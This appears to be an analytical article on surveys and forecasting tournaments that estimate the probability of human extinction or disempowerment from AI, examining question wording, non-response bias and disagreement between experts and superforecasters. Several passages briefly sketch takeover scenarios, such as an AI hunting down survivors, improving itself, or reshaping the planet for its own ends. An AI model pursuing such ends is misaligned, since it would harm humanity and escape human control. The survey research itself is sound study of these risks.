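Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics had not responded to their survey. One sceptic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who was a keynote speaker at the first conference, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 non-respondents at random, urged them by personal email to reply, and got three more responses. The three did not consistently predict later dates for machine intelligence, but they were too few to represent all 379 non-respondents.

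### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. It contacts far more people than Müller and Bostrom did and recruits them differently. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes individually to every author it can contact from a fixed set of leading publication venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, bringing the number of invitations to around 20,000.

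The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts announced the survey beforehand, sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. It also tested the questions on volunteers who said aloud what they thought each one meant.

Every respondent gets a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, but with a much stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, rather than do most professions as well as a typical person. The worst of the five outcomes is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

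Later in the survey, each respondent gets one of three questions, chosen at random. The general version asks how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The control version asks how likely the same outcome is as a result of human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third version, added in 2023, asks the general question with a limit of 100 years. Random assignment lets AI Impacts compare answers to the different versions without worrying that different sorts of people received them.

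| Round | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | | 5% | |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
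| 2024 | General | | 10% | 18.3% |
| 2024 | Three versions pooled | 1,489 | | 18.2% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 figure, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives those for 2022 and 2023. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the 2024 figures when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In 2023, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%. On that question, 38% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more, compared with between 41% and 51% on the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Even so, about 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

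In both years in the table, the question about losing control of AI got higher answers than the question about AI advances in general. This is logically inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity. The difference is an effect of question wording, and it is as large as the gap between 5% and 10% that people quote as a change in opinion.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But answers to the general and control versions barely changed. The 2022 figures for those versions are based on about 150 people each, so a shift of a few points could have gone undetected.

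AI Impacts collected answers for the 2024 round in December 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Portfolio reports that, across the three versions combined, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%.

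The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion moved much less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can make the median jump. For example, if 48% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if another 3% of respondents move up. The mean on the general version of the question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half the sample received that version, as in 2023, the rise is about two standard errors, so it may be real but is not much larger than chance could produce.

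The expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence changed much more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 round. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. These results are consistent because the question about extremely bad outcomes sets no deadline, but someone who thinks the danger depends on having enough time for safety work might have expected the risk to rise as the forecast date moved earlier.

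The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when published, so the respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 or the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers' estimates could be higher or lower than the survey's results, and the ESPAI data can't reliably show which.

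### The people who did not reply

The 2023 survey got replies from 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the medians would be too high. Grace addresses this concern separately for people who started the survey and people who never did.

Only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year question because the others received one of two other versions, not because they skipped it, as some readers had concluded. Of all respondents, 95% answered one of the three versions. Few people left the survey when extinction came up, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. As a worst case, Grace supposes that the least worried 5% dropped out and that another 5%, again the least worried, skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

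The 85% who did not respond are harder to account for. Grace points out that the invitation was vague and that only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2022 she tried different institutional logos and affiliations, in case organisations known for worrying about AI attracted worried people. She found no systematic difference in response, but admits that this was not a careful experiment. Specialists in AI safety probably reply more often, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

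Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. People with so little interest in AI risk are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to raise the alarm, so campaigners did not produce the 5%.

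The median could still be too high, even without a campaign, if people who would have given lower probabilities were less likely to reply. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, a difference of about nine points, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. Researchers who consider such questions pointless may stay away, as Dreyfus did. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to give their reasons, and two of the 12 who did mentioned consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to long-term risks instead of "systemic problems".

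Known differences between groups could bias the results in different directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

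Even if the 85% who did not respond would all have answered zero, about a thousand researchers who had recently published at a leading venue still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Before ESPAI, Grace says, people often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that assumption at any plausible level of bias, but it is much less reliable as an estimate of what the typical researcher believes.

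### The probability of a disaster and the biggest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. They argue that ESPAI treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, when their expertise is in building AI systems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the questions. It pointed to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as an existential threat on a par with nuclear weapons, and reported critics' complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination.

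Grace agrees that the forecasts are not highly reliable. But she argues that governments have to guess about the future of AI whenever they choose between speeding it up and regulating it, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it doesn't show that 5% is close to the truth. Grace and colleagues also say that AI researchers have no known talent for forecasting.

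O'Donovan's team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them describe their concerns in their own words. Only 3% were most worried about a threat to human existence, according to the team's RAI UK summary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use came up in 11% of answers, misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%.

The 3% and 51% figures are compatible because they come from different questions. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI eventually destroys humanity, and is certain that it is already spreading false information, would count among ESPAI's 51%. If asked what worries her most, she might well say misinformation, because she sees it every day. That answer would put her among the 97% in O'Donovan's survey.

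ESPAI contains evidence that many researchers think this way. In 2024 its respondents also rated how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 83% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Only 46% chose those ratings for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These ratings of concern follow roughly the same order that O'Donovan's team found. Saeri, Graham and colleagues also set out to rank AI's dangers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using a Delphi panel of 272 experts.

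The title of RAI UK's summary asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answers, "Our survey suggests not." The 3% figure can't support that conclusion, because it counts only the researchers who put this threat first. Only 7% put jobs first, but that doesn't mean the other 93% are unconcerned about jobs. No single topic dominated the answers, so this way of counting would make almost any danger look unimportant.

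Reports on ESPAI often wrongly present its results as a forecast of extinction. The question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, and Grace says it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. She suspects the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction and AI researchers seem to talk more about other outcomes.

O'Donovan's survey has a worse non-response problem than ESPAI. About 4% of the researchers invited took part, and about 20% of the completed surveys appear to have been excluded from the analysis, according to AI Impacts, which is a rival. The main worries of the researchers who did not take part are unknown.

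### Asking people who are already worried

Some surveys are aimed at people who work on catastrophic risk. In February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were going to attend, who were leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

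Their median was five times the 5% that ESPAI's respondents gave in 2023 for the risk from AI within 100 years. The summit's question wasn't limited to AI, and the 59 respondents had probably seen more recent AI systems, but a gap of that size is almost certainly due partly to who attends such a summit. Years of studying the subject may have persuaded these people that the danger is great, in which case their answers deserve extra weight. Or they may have chosen the work because they already thought so, in which case the survey mostly measures the beliefs they started with.

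In ESPAI, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the others. This is a little evidence that even among ordinary AI researchers, those who think more about the subject worry somewhat more, but the survey doesn't show whether the thought or the worry came first.

The research group Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania reported on them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that figure absurdly high. Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts and says the sample isn't representative. Those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

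Self-selection can have an even stronger effect on an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of ESPAI's general question from people who attended an event about AI and extinction at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in ESPAI's 2023 survey. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently, offered ranges to choose from, and was asked more than two years later, which may explain some of the gap. But the respondents had also chosen to attend the event, and they were not a sample of AI researchers or any other population.

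In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 9.7% of them expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, while 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good one. The 9.7% is the share of respondents who expected that outcome, not an estimate of its probability. If all 103 had believed in a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a good outcome, they could all have said they expected AI to turn out well.

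## How much do the answers depend on wording and on who replies?

Most people answering a survey about extinction have to come up with a number on the spot, so the form of the question can influence their answer. The XPT's organisers found by far the largest measured effect in a study of the public that they ran alongside the tournament.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The organisers asked one group for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. They showed another group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 5% in the first group and 1 in 30 million in the second, roughly a million times lower. Grace and colleagues say that the respondents were college graduates, so a lack of schooling is unlikely to explain the gap.

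An answer of 5% makes extinction 15,000 times as likely as the death by lightning, while 1 in 30 million makes it a hundredth as likely. People in the second group could make that comparison before they answered. But neither format is neutral. On a percentage scale, 1% looks like a very small number, while a list of rare events can lead people to think the organisers expect a tiny one. The organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

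If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's median of 5% would be weak evidence of what they believe. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, doubts that they would. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule chance. But the college graduates in the percentage group also had a median of 5%, and by the same reasoning their answers should not have been affected.

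Her other arguments are better. People who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines have probably seen more examples of rare events, so if such examples lowered estimates, these people should give lower answers than other respondents. They don't, though this isn't conclusive, because they may have started thinking about the subject because they were already worried. As far as Grace knows, the effect has appeared in only one study, and even if it is widespread, the lower numbers might not be more reliable. ESPAI could test for the effect among researchers by asking a random half of them to answer in the form "1 in X".

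ESPAI also shows a smaller effect of question format. In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9.0%, but their mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%. The first figure should usually be at least as high as the second, because the "extremely bad" question assumes high-level machine intelligence and could cover other disasters too. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the first figure by reminding people of the other four.

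### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI asks when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, or very close to it. Slow adoption can't explain a delay, because both questions are only about what is feasible. Both also tell respondents to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

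In the 2024 round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap between the two dates was even larger in earlier rounds.

| Round | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
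| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

ESPAI assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar opinions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain a gap of half a century only if respondents thought a major disruption very likely. The question about occupations follows others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This seems the more promising explanation, because picturing the hardest job to automate probably makes the date seem further away.

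*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the question about tasks in words close to Müller and Bostrom's older definition, which covered only most professions. This makes the gap look less strange than it is, because a long delay between most professions and all occupations would be reasonable.

Reversing the question also changes the date. ESPAI gives half its respondents a set of years and asks for the probability of reaching the milestone by each. It gives the other half a set of probabilities and asks for the years. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Grace's team then fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps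 involve judgement, so the published date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

These differences can affect estimates of risk. Suppose a researcher thinks AI will become dangerous only once it can replace people at everything. If she uses the forecast for occupations, she gives that about a 50% chance this century. Using the forecast for tasks could at most double her estimate of the risk by 2100, because the chance can't exceed 100%. The effect could be larger for earlier deadlines. The 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance that AI could do every occupation by 2037. It gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests about 30% by 2037. Her estimate of the risk by 2037 could therefore triple.

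More generally, if researchers who work on AI every day have no settled view of when it will be able to do all human work, they are unlikely to have a more settled view of whether it will kill everyone. The medians for ESPAI's risk questions have stayed between 5% and 10% whatever the wording, which is somewhat reassuring, but the versions differ by only a phrase or two. None of them first asks respondents to picture, for example, the most remote survivors an AI system would have to reach.

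### Extinction and disempowerment

ESPAI's direct risk questions always combine extinction with severe disempowerment, so the survey can't measure how much disempowerment adds to the answers. A respondent who answers 5% might be assigning 4% to disempowerment and only 1% to extinction.

Grace suspects from the write-in answers that extinction's share is low. She adds that people may think of different causes when they read "extinction" than when they read "disempowerment". Someone who reads only "extinction" may think of an engineered virus, while someone who reads the longer phrase may also think of people gradually handing every important decision to machines. The longer phrase may therefore raise the estimate by bringing to mind more causes of disaster as well as more outcomes. Asking each respondent for two separate probabilities would show how large the difference is.

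Some surveys ask about a much broader event than extinction. In 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term risk from AI estimated the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 30%. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that these results were about the fourth highest of roughly 15 estimates. The broad wording may partly explain this, since humanity could survive comfortably for millions of years and still miss most of what it might have achieved.

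In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, according to Grace and colleagues. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, and the result can't be converted into a probability of extinction. A nuclear war might leave survivors, and someone who gives such a catastrophe a 1% chance could reasonably agree or disagree that it is plausible.

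### Who was in the room

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares himself surveyed the audience before and after, together with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and moderated the discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results.

Before the talk, the audience's median was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The gap reflects the question's wording as well as who attended. Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's question by telling the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This assumption excludes much of the regulation that might prevent a disaster.

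Another of their questions was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two earlier polls had used exactly the same wording, which allows a cleaner comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed between the polls, but much of the gap between the audience and the undergraduates is probably due to the audience having chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

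Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median overstates the shift. Fifty-four respondents gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

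Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though Kestin and Soares warn that this group is too small to support firm conclusions. They also acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that the risk is high may feel pressure to give a high estimate, even anonymously. Because the answer ranges were wide, a small change of mind could either go unnoticed or count as a jump of 20 points. The study also covered only one event with one speaker, so another talk might have had a different effect.

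An hour of argument raised the audience's mean by about six points, far less than the 34-point gap that already existed between the audience's mean and that of ESPAI's researchers.

Surveys of similar people can also produce different results. In 2019 another team surveyed researchers who had published at the two conferences that ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022. These researchers gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in each of those two ESPAI surveys. About 20% of those invited in 2019 took part, a rate similar to ESPAI's, so a difference in response rates is unlikely to explain the gap.

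### What a median can hide

A median can hide disagreement. In the XPT, where specialists and skilled forecasters tried to persuade one another, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. But on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by ten, 27 of the 29 AI specialists' answers were spread roughly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty, with no cluster around 3%. The other two answers were far lower.

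Suppose 29 people gave answers spaced evenly on this scale from 0.1% to 100%. The median would be 3.2%, but only five of the answers would be between half and twice that. Another group, in which everybody said between 2% and 4%, could have almost the same median, so the median alone doesn't show how many people gave an answer close to it.

The XPT also included 88 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments. Their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. About half of them gave answers near zero that differed by many factors of ten, which is visible on the logarithmic scale but not on an ordinary chart. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest.

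Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median. The interval shows how precisely the median is known, not how closely the forecasters agree. It gets narrower as more people take part, even if their opinions remain just as far apart. For the much smaller group of AI specialists, the interval is 0.49% to 10%.

Shorter deadlines produce an even wider spread. The AI specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Some of this disagreement has little practical importance. Forecasts of one in a million and one in a billion differ by a factor of 1,000, but both forecasters are almost certain that humanity will survive. The disagreement between 1% and 50% matters much more, even though those estimates differ only by a factor of 50.

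Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question. The models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models were trained on many of the same texts, probably including reports of earlier surveys, so the similarity of their estimates is weak evidence that 10% is right.

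## What happened when specialists and skilled forecasters argued it out?

Most survey respondents answer alone, in a few minutes, and never hear an objection. In the XPT, domain experts and superforecasters had four months to argue in writing, with detailed definitions and cash prizes for good explanations. The organisers hoped the two groups would move towards a shared answer. At the end, the median expert still thought human extinction by 2100 six times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

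### How the tournament worked

In 2021, Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament, soon after Ord's book came out and while COVID-19 was making global disasters easier to imagine. Karger told 80,000 Hours that earlier estimates were hard to compare because a "risk from AI" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. His team spent about six months on definitions, and its definition of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was about three pages long.

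The public call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, sent interested people to a form that asked for their views on existential risk. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third helped settle disagreements. The organisers also approached superforecasters personally and on a forum where many of them talk. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports 169 final participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts.

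Participants first made forecasts in private. The organisers then grouped superforecasters into teams, grouped experts from different fields into separate teams, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also received a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, on topics such as the cost of training the largest AI system. Karger estimated that participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

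The organisers set money aside to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. Few people would care about a $10 bonus in 2100, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. To encourage persuasion, they gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful.

According to Karger, the published long-range forecasts are mainly the participants' own beliefs, for which they were not paid. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, is therefore only partly right to call the forecasts incentivised. Nobody gained or lost money by saying 3% instead of 0.3%, though the payments may have made people think harder.

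### What they predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that domain experts gave a median 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The table breaks these forecasts down by cause. In the rows for AI and nuclear weapons, "experts" means specialists in that subject, and in the bottom row it means all the experts. Some cells are blank because Hadshar gives superforecasters' medians for every cause but experts' medians only for AI.

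| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100: superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100: experts | Extinction by 2100: superforecasters | Extinction by 2100: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | | 0.01% | |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | | 0.0018% | |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
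| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The figures for pathogens come from a single survey after the tournament. Participants never debated them because the project's funders worried that a long discussion of engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas. The nuclear experts' 0.55% is also less reliable because it comes from only about ten people.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Their median probability of extinction by AI was about a sixth of their median for an AI catastrophe, compared with about one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 550 for natural pandemics. A war or a plague tends to miss people in bunkers and on remote islands. Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that participants ranked AI as the top extinction risk because it could hunt down survivors.

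In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute says. In relative terms, the gaps on these two risks were almost the same. Nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, compared with an eightfold gap on AI. The two groups agreed almost exactly on asteroids and similar risks, so the experts did not simply inflate every small probability.

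The two groups' estimates of AI risk also differed by a larger factor for earlier deadlines. AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02% and superforecasters put it at 0.0001%, a factor of 200. The factor was about 37 for 2050 (1.1% and 0.03%) and eight for 2100. Superforecasters expected the danger to come later, with more than nine-tenths of their risk for the century falling after 2050, compared with less than two-thirds of the experts'.

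### How far opinions moved

At the start, the median AI expert privately forecast a 6% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. The superforecasters had also lowered their forecast, moving away from the experts' figure rather than toward it.

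Even this much convergence may have little to do with persuasion. Karger says the change is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and forecasts from people who have spent months on the same team are not. The experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters (51% against 19%, according to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement). If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks those who left would not have revised much anyway. He trusts the final medians but considers the dropouts a serious problem for measuring changes of opinion.

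Some exchanges were unlikely to change anyone's forecast. Karger recalls an expert basing a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replying that this was one random philosopher's opinion, not evidence, after which the two made no further progress. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the other person revised their forecast. These revisions were too rare or too small to bring the groups' medians together.

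### Why the arguments failed to persuade

Several participants blame the format. One said in a comment on the institute's announcement that a single pandemic forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. That participant's team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls, because comment threads seemed inadequate for such complicated subjects. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complains in an account Alexander quotes at length that the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

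Karger read many of the debates as they happened. He found some excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." He would now ask fewer questions and organise the arguments more tightly. Low effort probably explains part of the failure, but it does not seem to be the main cause. When the institute gave people more time and a single subject in 2023, their views did not come much closer together.

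Alexander rejects the idea that the participants simply weren't very good at forecasting these risks. He calculates from past plagues that the chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100 would be about 20% if nothing had changed. Experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4%, both of which seem reasonable given modern medicine. The two groups also largely agreed about global warming, where the models are good. They disagreed about engineered pandemics, global nuclear war and AI, none of which has any precedent.

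The choice of experts is a more serious worry. Karger calls them a "convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many may already have been worried about AI. On the other hand, McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and Alexander suspects that some of the AI experts had barely come across the arguments about extinction.

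Selection doesn't seem to have produced an unusually frightened group of AI experts. Their 3% was lower than ESPAI's usual median of 5%, although ESPAI's questions were broader. Selection also affected the superforecasters, three of whom told Karger they were declining because they didn't believe in the risks and expected not to enjoy the exercise. If they and others like them had joined, the superforecasters' median might have been lower and the gap with the experts wider.

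According to McCluskey, many of the superforecasters saw the progress of 2022 as another round of the hype that had surrounded AI for decades, in which human-level machines were always said to be about 30 years away. They pointed out that earlier technologies, including the internet, had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey thought the industry had recently gone from overstating its progress to understating it, but he couldn't present the evidence in a way that sceptics would accept. His main success was with a sceptic who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the sceptic came to think the problem might be solvable.

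Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust cautiously. This works well when people agree on what counts as similar, but with AI they don't. Those who compare it with earlier technologies find no extinctions, while those who compare it with the arrival of a cleverer species find many. They couldn't decide which comparison to use by gathering more data about either one.

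The teams' written summaries show a similar split over how AI could kill everyone. Sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them and might look for resources in space instead. Worried participants replied that there are many possible methods, that an AI might invent new ones by improving itself, and that it might need to succeed only once. The sceptics' point about effort is a good argument against an AI killing everyone on purpose, but it is weaker against another scenario in the summaries, in which an AI changes the planet for its own ends, for example by cooling it, and people die as a side effect.

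### How much depended on the speed of AI progress

Experts and superforecasters did not differ much on how quickly AI would improve. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, as the organisers defined it, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI that had written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2038 and 2050. Alexander reports that the groups' forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030 differed little or not at all.

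A survey after the tournament tested the matter more directly by asking participants to assume that powerful AI had arrived. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. A separate question assumed instead that world output in some year had exceeded the previous record by more than 15%. These were the medians among those who answered the survey:

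| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| 15% growth by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| 15% growth by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

When both groups assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the AI experts' risk estimate for 2100 is still six times the superforecasters', so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap. The gap narrows to a factor of three when both assume explosive economic growth. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. The groups seem to have roughly agreed on what AI would be able to do but not on how fast it would change the world.

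I would be too quick to treat that as settled, however, if the table were read without its details.

The narrowing comes from the experts, who gave 3% after explosive growth but 6% after AGI, perhaps because a booming economy suggests that AI is still doing what people want. Only 23 experts answered these questions. The later survey also asked about "human extinction" without giving the tournament's definition or mentioning the cause.

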